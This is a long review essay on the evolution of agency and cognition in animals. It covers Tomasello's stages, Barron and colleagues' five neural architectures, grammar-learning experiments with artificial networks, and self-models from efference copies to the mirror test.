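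He therefore prefers tasks in which the infant must resist a strong pull towards the wrong option. An eight-month-old who sees a toy go under a single cloth will pull the cloth away. But if the infant has found the toy under cloth A and then watches it go under cloth B, it often searches under A again. Infants reliably search under B from about 11 months. Until about the same age, they tend to reach straight for a toy behind glass and bump into the glass instead of reaching round it.

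This evidence supports a gradual change in self-control better than a sudden one. Adele Diamond's 1985 study, which Tomasello cites, varied the delay between hiding the toy and letting the infant search. At seven and a half months, a delay of under two seconds produced the error. The delay needed to produce it rose by about two seconds a month, to over ten seconds by 12 months. An experimenter who used only a five-second delay would see infants go from failing to passing within weeks, even though their underlying ability had grown steadily.

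In a similar test for animals, they first learn to take food from an opaque cylinder through its open ends, then get a transparent one and have to resist going straight for the food. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues gave this test and a related one to 36 species of mammals and birds. Scores varied widely and tended to rise with brain size. This fits the idea that self-control comes in degrees at least as well as the idea that it is a tier an animal either has or lacks.

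### Apes that check what they know

*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) reviews the experiments that provide the evidence for a reflective tier. Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter showed chimpanzees and orangutans two opaque tubes, one containing food. Apes that had seen the food go in chose a tube almost at once. Apes that had not often bent down to look inside before choosing, as if they knew that they did not know where the food was.

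Call's follow-up study counts against a possible simpler explanation of this, that apes just take food they see and search when they see none. When apes heard food rattle inside a tube, they chose that tube without looking. When they looked into one tube and found it empty, they took the other without checking. They looked more often when the food was especially good or when more time had passed since they last saw it.

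In a later experiment, apes chose the place that seemed to hold the best food and then saw evidence that a different place might be better. Many of them looked at the first place again before making a final choice. Tomasello regards reconsidering a decision in this way, when new evidence appears, as the mark of rational agency.

He also reports that several mammals outside the primates do not seek missing information in this way. But in 2004 Robert Hampton and colleagues gave rhesus macaques a similar tube task, and the monkeys usually looked before choosing when they had not seen the food go in. If that ability needs a reflective tier, that tier evolved before great apes did. Bennett's mentalizing stage, which he places in the first primates, fits this result better.

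Tomasello suggests that competition for food drove the change. Fruit grows in patches that a dominant animal can monopolise, so a weaker one benefits from working out what its rival can see. Brian Hare and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees can do this by letting a subordinate and a dominant compete for two pieces of food, one behind a barrier on the subordinate's side. The subordinate usually went for the food that the dominant could not see, even when it had to choose before the dominant's door opened, so it was not just reacting to the other's movements. When the barrier was transparent, it showed no preference.

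On Tomasello's account, apes first learned to monitor their own goals and perceptions, then attributed the same states to rivals. In another experiment that supports this link, chimpanzees saw into one box through its screen lid. The experimenters then moved the boxes so that this lid now looked opaque to the chimpanzees, while a human competitor looked at it from the original angle. The chimpanzees avoided that box when competing for food, which suggests that they used their own earlier view to work out what the human could see.

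The link between this ability and fruit is much weaker. Many monkeys, bats and birds also depend on patchy fruit, and Tomasello says the conditions that led to the change are unknown. He proposes comparing species, since on his theory the animals that regulate themselves best should also be best at predicting others.

### Shared goals in children

Great apes pursue their own goals skilfully, but Tomasello thinks only humans form goals that belong to a pair or a group. Kling, in *Cooperation Requires Large Brains*, describes experiments in which a chimpanzee that is rewarded first takes its reward and leaves, while a young child keeps working until the partner is rewarded too. Chimpanzees also fail to find hidden food when a person points to it, a task that is easy for human infants. They pass a closely matched control task, so the failure is unlikely to come from fear or lack of interest.

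Tomasello traces shared goals to hunting and gathering in pairs, which he thinks became important within the last million years. A hunter who kept all the meat would soon have had no partners, so selection favoured people who shared fairly and cared about their reputation. He assigns these joint agents to *Homo heidelbergensis*, an early human species, and dates the larger cultural groups with common rules to roughly the last 200,000 years. Stone tools and sites with butchered animals can show that people cooperated, but not whether they felt obliged to one another.

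### Living species as stand-ins for ancestors

Tomasello tests squirrels because no one can test an early mammal, and every account of this kind has the same problem with extinct ancestors. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* gives the standard justification for inferring an ancestor's abilities from living apes. If all the living great apes have an ability, they probably inherited it from a common ancestor, because several species are unlikely to have evolved it separately within a short time.

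This argument is reasonable for great apes, which share an ancestor from about 14 million years ago and include several species that researchers have tested. It is much weaker for the earlier stages. Squirrels and humans share an ancestor from perhaps 90 million years ago, more than 100 million years after the first mammals. Showing that the first mammals could plan would require evidence from platypuses and opossums, whose lines branched off earlier. Lizards are a worse stand-in for early vertebrates than squirrels are for early mammals. Their line separated from ours around 320 million years ago, some 200 million years after the first vertebrates, which were fish. Tomasello says in the interview that he chose lizards partly because there is little research on fish.

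Kozintsev defends the method up to a point. When lineages branch off one after another and then change little, their living members can show roughly what the shared ancestors were like. He notes that the primatologist Richard Wrangham even put the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees in the chimpanzee genus. But the lack of change has to be shown for each ability separately. A lizard may have kept an old body plan while its ways of learning changed.

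Kozintsev is more critical of the gaps between stages, because Tomasello's scheme leaves out fish, amphibians and the smaller primates. If an ability grew by the same small amount every million years from the first vertebrates to humans, a researcher who tested only lizards, squirrels, chimpanzees and people would still find four separate levels. Kozintsev concludes that Tomasello has shown only one clear break, the appearance of language.

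Tomasello (2024) proposes a gradual transition from each of his four stages to the next, although Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, calls the stages "qualitatively distinct". He therefore claims that they differ in kind only in a weak sense that allows intermediate cases. The macaques in the tube experiment may be one such case.

### From a tower to a network

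A tower implies that any animal with a higher ability also has the lower ones. Godfrey-Smith tests this against a 2013 survey of learning in invertebrates and finds that it holds near the bottom. He adds a floor between the Darwinian and Skinnerian ones for Humean creatures, named after David Hume, which are capable of classical conditioning. In the survey, every group that could learn from its actions was also capable of classical conditioning, while only classical conditioning had been reported in spiders and wasps.

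The order makes sense, because classical conditioning needs little more than a connection that strengthens when two nerve cells fire together. To learn from its actions, an animal also has to register their results and use them to change what it does next. But the survey may have gaps. Godfrey-Smith wrote that he did not know whether anyone had looked for associative learning in box jellyfish, and the 2023 experiment later found it there.

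Above the Skinnerian level, Dennett's tower no longer forms a single sequence. Suppose the wind shakes a branch and fruit falls. A Humean creature will expect fruit the next time the wind blows. A Skinnerian creature may shake a branch by accident, get fruit and do it again. An animal that understands causes could watch the wind and then shake the branch itself, without needing the accident. Godfrey-Smith calls this a Pearlian creature, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In 2014 Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a puzzle box to test for this ability. The crows failed, although two-year-old children passed.

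Forming abstract concepts, mapping space and imitating others are steps beyond trial and error, and an animal may have one without the others. Even stingrays and red-footed tortoises can imitate, although Dennett puts social learning at the top of his tower. Copying can spread early in evolution because it spares animals trial and error. In a 1989 model by Alan Rogers, imitators spread through a population of learners until so many animals are copying that their information is often out of date.

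Godfrey-Smith describes the result as a tower that dissolves into a network, with paths that separate and sometimes rejoin. He accepts that researchers may still find a single innovation behind several of these abilities. The network does not depend on his wider case for gradual change, since each path could still contain sharp steps.

### Where the honeybee fits

A bee is clearly Skinnerian, because it learns which flowers have food. Honeybees also find their way home after disruptions that simpler methods of navigation should not be able to handle, which suggests that they have some kind of map. A map could let a bee compare routes before flying, as a Popperian creature would, but no one has shown that bees do this. A returning forager's dance indicates the direction and distance of food, and other bees fly there without having tested the place. This is a limited form of the borrowed knowledge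 that Dennett put on the top floor.

In Bennett's scheme, bees inherited steering. He places the origin of reinforcing in the first vertebrates, but bees also learn from reward, so this kind of learning is either older than vertebrates or evolved more than once. Bennett's account of simulating depends on the neocortex, which bees lack, so it does not cover them, regardless of what they can do with their mental maps.

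Tomasello says in the interview that he does not know about insects and octopuses. According to Kozintsev, parallel evolution gave ants and bees the beginnings of agency. Some experiments suggest that bees have more than the beginnings. Bees that have learned to choose the larger of two shapes can apply the rule to a new pair, even when the smaller one is more like the shape they learned to choose. Tomasello explains the six-month-olds' behavior by attraction to a single object, but this cannot explain what the bees do, because the right answer depends on comparing the two shapes. However, the bees may be comparing only what they see, and not the imagined results of two actions.

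In 2013 Clint Perry and Andrew Barron let bees leave a trial without choosing. Bees that left gave up the chance of a reward but avoided the risk of a bitter punishment. The bees left more often when the choice was difficult, which improved their success rate on the trials they completed. Perry and Barron note that simple associations might explain the result. The same doubt applies to monkeys trained on similar tasks, so it does not justify crediting monkeys, but not bees, with monitoring their uncertainty.

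If bees have an executive tier, they almost certainly evolved it separately from mammals. Tomasello could then keep his tiers as types of control system that can arise on different branches, but not as a single sequence of ancestors. A bee version of the tube task would help to show which tiers have evolved in insects. Researchers could let bees inspect two feeders before choosing between them, and see whether they inspect only when they lack the information they need.

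## Changes in brain architecture as evolutionary transitions

Dennett, Bennett and Tomasello all define their stages by abilities. Bees are a problem for this approach because they have some of these abilities without the ancestry or the kind of brain that should go with them. Barron and colleagues think transitions should be identified by changes in how a nervous system is organised, rather than by abilities. They count such a change as a transition if it widens the range of abilities that later generations can evolve.

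### Why wiring rather than abilities

Psychologists do not agree on which mental abilities are basic and which are built from others. A list of key abilities therefore tends to reflect what its author finds striking, often whatever makes humans special.

Selection cannot act on future benefits, and this is also a problem for explaining language. Language is very useful once everyone has it, but that does not explain how it helped the first speakers, when few others could understand them. A change in the brain's wiring avoids this problem if it first spreads by doing an old job more efficiently.

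Barron and colleagues define a nervous system's computational architecture as its basic operations, representations, memory and routes of information flow. They focus mostly on the routes, which they call control flow. In the nematode *C. elegans*, signals run mainly one way, from the senses through the brain to the muscles. In a fruit fly, two-way loops connect the main parts of the brain, so a signal can go round several times before the fly acts. Researchers can see this difference in maps of the two nervous systems without first judging how intelligent either animal is.

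### The five architectures

Hydra, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, has a *decentralised* architecture. Its nerve cells form a net with no brain, and most control is local, between sensory cells and the muscles near them. The net contains three separate networks, which make the body narrower, pull it into a ball, or stretch it in response to light. A net like this can coordinate a body too large for chemical signals to coordinate quickly, and supports habituation, sensitisation and simple associations.

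In a *centralised* architecture, like that of the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, clusters of nerve cells in the head receive signals from the main sense organs and send commands down two nerve cords. Because information from different senses meets in one place, the animal can set one priority for its whole body. Barron and colleagues link this arrangement to learning that combines several senses or depends on context, and they think complex bodies with limbs are impossible without it.

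Insects have a *recurrent* architecture, in which later stages of processing feed back into earlier ones. Activity can keep circulating after a stimulus has gone, which may be how a bee remembers a coloured sample while it flies to a fork. Recurrence also lets an insect account for how its own movements change what it senses, and make simple predictions about the results of its actions. This is especially relevant to agency, because an animal that acts to bring about a result needs some way to represent that result beforehand.

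Vertebrates and cephalopods have a *laminated* architecture, in which several recurrent systems work on the same information in parallel and influence one another. The name comes from the layers of the mammalian cortex, but birds have a similar organisation built from clusters of cells instead. For example, when a person learns a tennis serve, loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia help to select the goal, while loops between the cortex and the cerebellum refine the movement. With practice, some of the control moves from the cortex to the cerebellum.

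Lamination also makes further evolution easier. If several pathways contribute to the same job, one can take on a new job without disrupting the old one. Since the last common ancestor of vertebrates and cephalopods was probably a small wormlike creature, lamination almost certainly evolved at least twice.

The last architecture, *reflective*, takes its name from computer programs that can read and change their own instructions. Barron and colleagues give humans as the example. A cook who realises it would be quicker to chop everything first is changing how the task is done, as well as doing it. Language lets people give such instructions to one another and divide a task too complex for one person. Barron and colleagues do not say whether reflection or language came first. Ordinary computers can also change their own instructions, though programmers rarely use this feature. According to Science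 in Public's *Five steps to a world of intelligent life*, a press release about the theory, AI is a long way from joining the list.

Each architecture builds on earlier ones, but Barron and colleagues picture their history as a tree rather than a ranking from worse to better with humans at the top. A nematode can survive damage that would cripple an animal with a more complex nervous system, and a short-lived animal may gain little from great flexibility.

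### Why selection might favour each change

Mathematicians have shown that even a simple network, with one layer of units between its input and its output, can approximate almost any function if it has enough units. Klein (2022) asks in *Explaining Neural Transitions through Resource Constraints* why more complex nervous systems evolved if a simple design is enough in principle. He answers that brains compete for limited time, space and energy. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy.

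A central brain saves wiring. Linking every pair among 10 sense organs and muscle groups takes 45 connections, while linking each of them to a brain takes 10. With 20 parts, the numbers are 190 and 20. A central brain also makes the animal more vulnerable, because damage to it affects all the connected parts.

Recurrence saves neurons by using them repeatedly. If processing a signal takes 12 steps and each step needs 10 neurons, a network with loops can use the same 10 neurons for every step. Without loops, the animal needs 120 neurons and has to supply them with energy all its life. Loops take longer and need more training, so they are an advantage only where the saving in neurons outweighs these drawbacks.

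Such savings could spread through a population even if they added no new ability. But Barron and colleagues give such explanations mainly for the first three architectures, and say much less about what first drove lamination and reflection. They suggest that selection for stability or robustness could also change an architecture. That could apply to lamination, since a brain with several pathways for one job can still do it after losing one. They present all of this as an account of how the transitions could have happened, since there is little direct evidence of how they did.

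Once a new architecture exists, the learning it allows can help preserve it. Suppose a population's usual food disappears. If the animals cannot learn, only those with an inborn taste for some other food survive, and the population loses the genetic variety of the rest. If they can learn to eat something else, more of them survive, and more of that variety remains for selection to act on later. As new abilities come to depend on the architecture, a return to the old one becomes less likely.

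Animals may be able to lose neurons after evolving them. Placozoans, tiny flat animals that creep over underwater surfaces, have no neurons. If they are the closest relatives of the cnidarians, as some genetic evidence suggests, their ancestors probably had neurons and lost them.

### How loops could build up gradually

The line between centralised and recurrent architectures is not entirely sharp. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that *C. elegans* has some loops, so they classify it by the direction in which most information flows, which is a matter of degree.

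A simple model shows how a gradual change in wiring could make a signal last much longer. Suppose a signal goes round a loop, taking a hundredth of a second per pass and keeping a fixed share of its strength each time. If it keeps half, it falls below 1% of its original strength after seven passes, or 0.07 seconds. If it keeps 90%, it lasts 44 passes, or about 0.4 seconds. If it keeps 99%, it lasts 459 passes, or about 4.6 seconds, which is long enough to link many events with their delayed results.

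Each small strengthening of the loop would lengthen the animal's memory slightly, but an animal that needed a two-second memory to catch its prey would seem to gain the ability quite suddenly. Real neurons are noisier than those in the model, but the model shows that a lineage could move gradually from a mostly one-way brain to a recurrent one. This is compatible with the account of Barron and colleagues, who say that a major transition need not be sudden.

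### Coordination before neurons

Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, adds an earlier stage, "transition zero", in which cells coordinated a whole body before any of them specialised in doing so. The evidence comes from living animals without neurons and from choanoflagellates, the closest living relatives of animals. Some choanoflagellates form colonies that filter bacteria from the water. The cells change shape together, altering the flow of water around the colony, which affects how well it feeds.

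Sponges can contract their whole bodies without muscles or nerves, and some "sneeze" to clear waste from their pores. Placozoans feed by arching their bodies over microbes and releasing enzymes onto them. They do this mainly with an upper layer of cells that can contract and signal to one another chemically. Because that layer also does other jobs, Nejad Kourki counts it as only slightly specialised, which makes placozoans a plausible model of an intermediate stage.

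Chemical signals between neighbouring cells are slow and weaken with distance. As bodies grew and animals had to catch prey or escape, some cells specialised in coordination, including neurons and, probably later, cells that release hormones. In a frightened vertebrate, nerves respond within seconds or less, while hormones can keep the body alert for hours. In the third stage, specialised cells joined to form larger structures, such as nerve cords and brains.

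Nejad Kourki matches the second and third stages to the decentralised and centralised architectures. The two accounts don't match after that, because one follows the formation of new tissues and organs and the other follows the flow of information. They also classify some animals differently. Barron and colleagues use a flatworm as their example of a centralised nervous system, while Nejad Kourki lists flatworms among the animals whose nervous systems lack much integration.

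Jellyfish are also hard to classify. They have no central brain, but some have sense organs containing local nerve centres, and the sense organs of box jellyfish can learn even when removed from the animal. So the boundary between a nerve net and a central nervous system seems to be broad. Nejad Kourki adds that nerve cells joined into larger structures separately in the line leading to jellyfish and in the line leading to worms, insects and vertebrates.

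For the history of agency, the earliest stage is a change in what controls behaviour. A single choanoflagellate controls its own behaviour, whereas a sponge contracts as a whole body with no part in charge.

### Grammars as a measure of architecture

In *Comparing cognition across major transitions using the hierarchy of formal automata* (2024), Klein and Barron compare brain architectures using a scale from computer science. An automaton is an idealised machine that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it according to a set of rules called a grammar. Automata with more powerful kinds of memory can apply more kinds of grammar.

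To check that every a in a string of a's and b's comes before every b, a machine has to remember only whether it has seen a b yet. A finite-state automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, can do this.

Now suppose that the numbers of a's and b's must also match, so that aaabbb is correct and aaabb is not. A machine with ten states cannot apply this rule to strings of every length. A string can begin with 11 different numbers of a's from zero to ten, so the machine must be in the same state after two of them. If those two numbers are three and seven, a machine that accepts aaabbb will also accept aaaaaaabbb, which is wrong. Adding more states only moves the mistake to longer strings.

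A stack, a memory that works like a pile of plates, solves the problem. The machine adds a plate for every a, removes one for every b, and accepts the string if it removes the last plate at the last letter. If the rule also requires the same number of c's, a single stack is not enough, because matching the b's removes all the plates. The machine needs something like a tape that it can go back and reread.

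Grammars that need only a finite-state automaton are called regular, those that need a stack are context-free, and those that need a rereadable tape of limited length are context-sensitive. The Turing machine, at the top, has an unlimited tape and can carry out any computation.

*Sequential Structure All the Way Down*, a blog post by a developer of tests for sequence learning, summarises how Klein and Barron place nervous systems on this scale. Gathering a nerve net into a central brain makes the system faster but leaves it at the same formal level, while recurrence adds a memory of earlier inputs. The scale therefore does not register centralisation, one of the five proposed transitions, which suggests that it measures only part of what the five architectures have in common.

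The post also describes a 2016 proposal by Rodriguez and Granger for how a brain might implement a stack. They suggest that the hippocampus stores recent items by replaying sequences of activity forwards, and retrieves the latest items first by replaying them backwards. They think that a species' ability to handle complex sequences depends on the size of its cortex relative to its hippocampus. That ratio can change gradually, but they argue that passing a certain value produced an abrupt gain in this ability in humans.

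Using grammars to classify minds calls for caution for two reasons. First, every real brain has a limited memory, so strictly speaking no animal is more than a finite-state machine. The higher levels can only describe how an animal handles sequences within its limits. Second, a system can reach a fairly high level without having a mind. A Venus flytrap usually snaps shut only when something touches its sensitive hairs twice in quick succession. *How (not) to Talk to a Plant* models this behaviour with an automaton that can count up to a limit, but adds that counting does not guarantee that the plant has any cognitive process.

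### A test with artificial networks

Voudouris, Barron and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition*, tested whether changes in wiring alone affect which grammars a network can learn. The team includes all three researchers who proposed the five architectures. For each grammar, they generated 500 correct and 500 incorrect 12-letter strings from a six-letter alphabet. They trained the networks on 800 strings and tested them on the other 200, although their methods section describes a 70/30 split.

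The team compared three designs. Feed-forward networks received all 12 letters at once. Plain recurrent networks moved along the string, reading 1 to 12 letters at a time and updating an internal memory at each step. Gated recurrent networks added units that controlled how much of the earlier memory to keep, which makes training more stable. The networks had 32 to 512 neurons and up to three layers. Some also had layers split into two channels that joined only at the end, to imitate lamination. The team reports 800 networks, although the settings it lists allow 2,400 combinations.

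The table shows the percentage of test strings that each design classified correctly, as estimated by a statistical model that adjusts for size and other differences between the networks. The figures in brackets are differences from the feed-forward networks, in percentage points.

| Grammar type | What makes a string correct | Feed-forward | Plain recurrent | Gated recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
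| Strictly local | only permitted short sequences appear | 96.49 | 95.52 (−0.97) | 97.81 (+1.32) |
| Locally testable | certain sequences must also appear | 91.20 | 88.12 (−3.08) | 93.20 (+2.00) |
| Threshold testable | certain sequences appear a limited number of times | 92.53 | 89.16 (−3.37) | 93.74 (+1.21) |
| Threshold testable with order | they must also appear in a set order | 92.72 | 90.33 (−2.39) | 93.38 (+0.66) |
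| Monadic second-order | a block repeats a number of times divisible by two, or by three | 86.83 | 87.11 (+0.28) | 89.63 (+2.80) |
| Context-free | the second half repeats, mirrors or pairs with the first | 92.53 | 91.59 (−0.94) | 95.46 (+2.93) |
| Context-sensitive | three parts pair with one another | 92.77 | 93.23 (+0.46) | 96.50 (+3.73) |

Gated recurrent networks did best on every grammar, beating feed-forward networks by between 0.66 and 3.73 points. Their lead averaged 1.3 points on the four simplest grammars and 3.2 points on the three most complex. Plain recurrent networks did worse than feed-forward ones on five of the seven. Going by the percentages, they did slightly better on the other two, although the published table also marks those differences with minus signs.

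Splitting the networks into channels made little difference on the four simplest grammars and lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.54 points on the others. This range assumes that a printed score of 83.23% is a misprint for 93.23%, as the difference listed beside it implies. Plain recurrent networks lost the most, 0.86 points on average, while feed-forward networks gained 0.08 points. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that lamination may need extra mechanisms to coordinate the channels. In the theory, the parallel systems of a laminated brain influence one another throughout, so two channels that meet only at the end are a poor model of such a brain.

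### Do the gaps show a difference in kind?

A gap of a few points can be important. On the context-sensitive grammar, gated recurrent networks misclassified about 3.5 strings in 100, about half as many as feed-forward networks, which misclassified about 7.2. But a difference in kind should mean that one design can learn the grammar and the other cannot. Feed-forward networks classified over 86% of strings correctly on every grammar, when guessing would have given 50%. The blog post's claim that the performance gap "widens sharply" with complexity is too strong, because the gap grew by about two points and was smallest on the fourth of the seven grammars.

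The strings were also too short to test the kinds of memory that define the higher levels. A finite-state machine with enough states can recognise any finite set of strings, so all seven grammars are formally at the same level when every string has 12 letters. In one type of context-free grammar, the first letter determined which letters could come seventh, the second determined the eighth, and so on. A network that saw seven letters at a time could check each pair directly without remembering anything. In the context-sensitive grammar, the partners were four places apart, so seeing five letters at a time was enough. Recurrent networks did best on these two grammar types when they saw seven and five letters at a time, respectively, which strongly suggests that they used this shortcut, as Voudouris and colleagues recognise.

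The team also uses the label "context-free" loosely, applying it both to the rule that the second half of a string mirrors the first and to the rule that it repeats the first. A stack returns the last item first, so it can check for mirroring but not for repetition.

A better test is to train networks on short strings and then give them longer ones. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues did this and found that only networks with an added stack or tape, not ordinary recurrent ones, could generalise on context-free and context-sensitive tasks. The developer who wrote the blog post reports that networks often fail to generalise even on regular grammars, because they learn which letters go in which positions instead of the rule.

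Voudouris and colleagues also point out that a recurrent network can take in a string piece by piece, while a feed-forward network built for 12 letters cannot take in a thirteenth. This is a difference in kind, and it matters for animals because events reach them one after another. It follows from the networks' design and does not depend on their scores, so no experiment was needed to establish it. In the experiment, recurrence helped only modestly in learning short strings, and only if the network had gates.

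The poor results of plain recurrent networks are a problem for the evolutionary account. If the first loops usually made performance worse, selection would have removed them. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to a transition barrier, which is hard to cross in either direction. Such a barrier would explain why these transitions are rare, but it makes it harder to explain how any lineage crossed it by ordinary selection.

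Efficiency is supposed to solve that problem, but the experiment does not test efficiency directly. A direct test would compare how many neurons each design needs to reach the same score. If a recurrent network with 64 neurons matched a feed-forward one with 256, selection could favour loops even though they added no accuracy. Voudouris and colleagues trained networks of many sizes, so their data may already allow this comparison.

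### Which came first, the wiring or the learning?

Saberi compares the five architectures with the five transitions in learning proposed by Ginsburg and Jablonka, and finds that the two lists roughly match.

| Architecture | Example | Corresponding transition in learning |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | hydra | first learning by means of neurons |
| Centralised | flatworm | limited associative learning |
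| Recurrent | insects | unlimited associative learning |
| Laminated | birds | imagination |
| Reflective | humans | symbols and cultural learning |

Barron and colleagues think wiring that used fewer resources usually came first and made new kinds of learning possible, whereas Ginsburg and Jablonka think selection for better learning reshaped the brain. Barron and colleagues could object that this second account explains a brain by benefits that came only after it had evolved. Saberi accepts that this is a risk but doubts that Ginsburg and Jablonka have clearly made the mistake. A simple version of the new learning may already have helped animals with the old wiring, so its benefits would have been immediate. He thinks this is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one transition to the next.

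Saberi also finds a gap in the case for efficiency, because which wiring is efficient depends on what the animal does, and learning can change that. Extra neurons for vision may be worth having for an animal that has learned to hunt, but a waste for one that filters food from the water. He therefore suggests that wiring and learning each drove changes in the other. For example, a central brain may have spread because it saved resources, then made limited associative learning possible. That learning would then have changed how animals competed, and so which wiring was worth having next. He would define the transitions by their structure first and add their effects on behaviour and ecology later.

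This is a plausible way to combine the two accounts, but their lists match less well for particular animals. Ginsburg and Jablonka put insects, octopuses and most vertebrates at the third stage, while Barron and colleagues put insects in a different category from octopuses and vertebrates. Sea anemones can learn associations without a central brain, although the table links associative learning to having one. In 2023 Michael Winding and colleagues published a complete map of the connections in a fruit fly larva's brain. The brain has many loops, yet experiments have found no second-order conditioning in larvae. This fits the view that wiring can exist before the abilities it makes possible, though the evidence comes from a young animal whose adult form has the ability, not from a separate lineage.

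To find out which came first, researchers could map the nervous systems of animals near the boundary, such as snails and segmented worms, and give the same species all five tests of unlimited associative learning. A species that had many loops but failed fair versions of the tests would support Barron and colleagues, while one that passed with mostly one-way wiring would support Ginsburg and Jablonka.

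## Self-models in animals, from sensing one's own movement to mirrors

Barron and colleagues suggest that loops in an insect's brain let it allow for the effects of its own movements on what it senses. To do that, the brain has to represent something about the insect itself. A self-model is an internal representation of an animal's own body, actions or states that helps to control its behaviour. Researchers use this term, or "self-awareness", for at least four abilities:

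- cancelling the sensory effects of one's own movements
- keeping a map of one's own body, such as its size and reach
- monitoring one's own knowledge or confidence
- recognising oneself, for example in a mirror

Sensing one's own movement and recognizing oneself in a mirror solve different problems, though people who ask whether an animal has a self often treat them as one ability, or as levels of one. A fly will struggle to steer if it can't account for its own turns when it sees the world move, but most animals never see a mirror.

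### Cancelling self-caused sensation

When a fly turns to the right, the image of its surroundings slides to the left across its eyes. The same thing happens when a gust pushes the fly to the right. The fly needs to correct for the gust but not for its own turn. Flies have a correcting reflex, which is why a fly inside a rotating striped drum turns with the stripes. If that reflex were always active, it would undo every voluntary turn.

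In 1950 the biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that the brain keeps a copy of each command to the muscles and subtracts the expected result from what the eyes detect. Suppose a fly commands a turn of 10 degrees to the right. The copy predicts that the image will slide 10 degrees to the left. If it does, the fly makes no correction. If a gust pushes the fly a further 4 degrees, the image slides 14 degrees. Subtracting the predicted 10 leaves 4 degrees that the fly's own command did not cause, so the fly turns back 4 degrees.

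To test this, they twisted a hoverfly's head upside down and fixed it there, which reversed the direction the image moved when the fly turned. Without a visible pattern around it, the fly moved normally. Among stripes, it spun in circles as soon as it began to move. When the fly turns 10 degrees to the right, the image now slides 10 degrees to the right, but the copy predicts 10 degrees to the left. Subtracting the prediction leaves a mismatch of 20 degrees, as if a gust had pushed the fly 20 degrees to the left. The fly corrects by turning 20 degrees further right, which produces a mismatch of 40 degrees, and so on. If the brain simply switched off the reflex during voluntary turns, the fly would not have spun.

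Later, researchers found such signals in the nervous system. In 2006 James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig identified a single neuron in crickets that dampens the response of hearing cells whenever the cricket chirps. In 2015 Anmo Kim, James Fitzgerald and Gaby Maimon recorded from motion-sensitive cells in flying fruit flies. When a fly turned voluntarily, the cells received a signal that opposed the visual response the turn would normally cause.

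Some animals learn to predict the sensory effects of their own actions. Certain African fish sense their surroundings by giving off weak electric pulses. In 1981 Curtis Bell blocked a fish's pulses while its brain kept sending the commands for them, and paired each command with an artificial electrical stimulus. When he stopped the stimulus after some minutes, the command alone changed the activity of the sensory cells in the direction opposite to the stimulus's effect. The cells had built up a negative image of what usually followed the command.

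The prediction can be useful even if it is inaccurate. With no copy, the reflex would undo all of a 10-degree turn. A copy that cancelled half the expected motion would leave 5 degrees to undo, and one that cancelled 90% would leave 1 degree. Selection could therefore improve the prediction in small steps.

This ability may also be very old. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, argue that any animal that moves actively has to link its own movements to what it senses. They would trace this simplest kind of self-awareness back to the first animals with central nervous systems. Godfrey-Smith also gives the ability a central place in his history of minds. It requires very little of a self, however, because the copy need only represent one command and its effect on one sense.

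### A map of the body

An animal also has to know what its body can do. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, the primatologist de Waal (2019) points out that a monkey needs to know whether a branch will hold its weight before landing on it.

Insects have similar knowledge. A fruit fly that comes to a gap tries to cross if its legs can reach the other side, and larger flies try wider gaps. In 2019 Roland Strauss and colleagues found that flies learn their reach from the way the scene shifts as they walk. Flies raised in the dark misjudged gaps until they had walked among vertical stripes in the light. In 2020 Sridhar Ravi and colleagues filmed bumblebees approaching a narrow opening. The bees first flew from side to side in front of it, and if it was narrower than their wingspan, they turned and flew through sideways.

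In 2017 Rachel Dale and Joshua Plotnik asked elephants standing on a mat to hand over a stick. The elephants usually stepped off the mat first when the stick was tied to it, but rarely did when the stick was loose. They apparently understood that their own weight was the obstacle.

Body maps can vary in accuracy and in how much of the body they cover. The flies and bees could succeed by storing one quantity, such as reach or width, while the elephants had to treat their whole body as one object among others.

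### The mirror test

The psychologist Gordon Gallup published the first experiment on mirror self-recognition in 1970. According to Quanta Magazine's *A ‘Self-Aware’ Fish Raises Doubts About a Cognitive Test* (2018), he gave mirrors to four chimpanzees, which at first reacted as if they saw a stranger. After a few days, they used the mirror to clean food from their teeth and inspect parts of their bodies. Gallup then anaesthetised them and dabbed red dye on their eyebrows and ears, and they touched the dye when they saw their reflections again. Two marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror did not touch the dye in 30 minutes, and macaques failed the test even after long exposure to mirrors.

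Researchers have since tried the test on many species. The table gives approximate pass rates for some of the best-known successes, compiled by Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*.

| Animal | Number tested | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 97 | 40% |
| Orangutans | 6 | 50% |
| Gorillas | 15 | 30% |
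| Asian elephants | 3 | 30% (one elephant) |
| Eurasian magpies | 5 | 40% (two birds) |
| Bottlenose dolphins | 4 | 100% |

Gallup thinks only chimpanzees, orangutans and humans have clearly passed the mirror test. Dolphins cannot touch a mark, so the evidence for them is that they spent longer looking at the marked side of their bodies.

The magpie result comes from a 2008 study by Helmut Prior and colleagues, who put coloured stickers on the birds' throats. In 2020 Manuel Soler and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no evidence of self-recognition. They had already tested nine jackdaws in 2014, and those birds removed their stickers about as often without a mirror as with one. The jackdaws could probably feel the stickers, and touch may also explain some of the magpies' behaviour.

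Failures are hard to interpret too. If 30% of elephants can pass, all three elephants in a test will fail about 34% of the time (0.7³). Results also depend on the procedure. Elephants failed an earlier test with a small mirror, but one passed when researchers used a mirror eight feet square and let the animals look behind it. Gorillas avoid staring at faces, so they may never study their reflections closely enough to notice a mark.

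Monkeys have passed the mirror test only with help. Rhesus macaques with surgical implants on their heads used a mirror to groom around the implants. In another study, experimenters shone an irritating laser on macaques' faces while the animals looked in a mirror, and rewarded them for touching the spot. After thousands of trials, the monkeys touched marks on themselves, but according to de Waal they also touched marks on walls and on other monkeys. He thinks such training makes the result meaningless, like teaching a monkey to type a line of Shakespeare.

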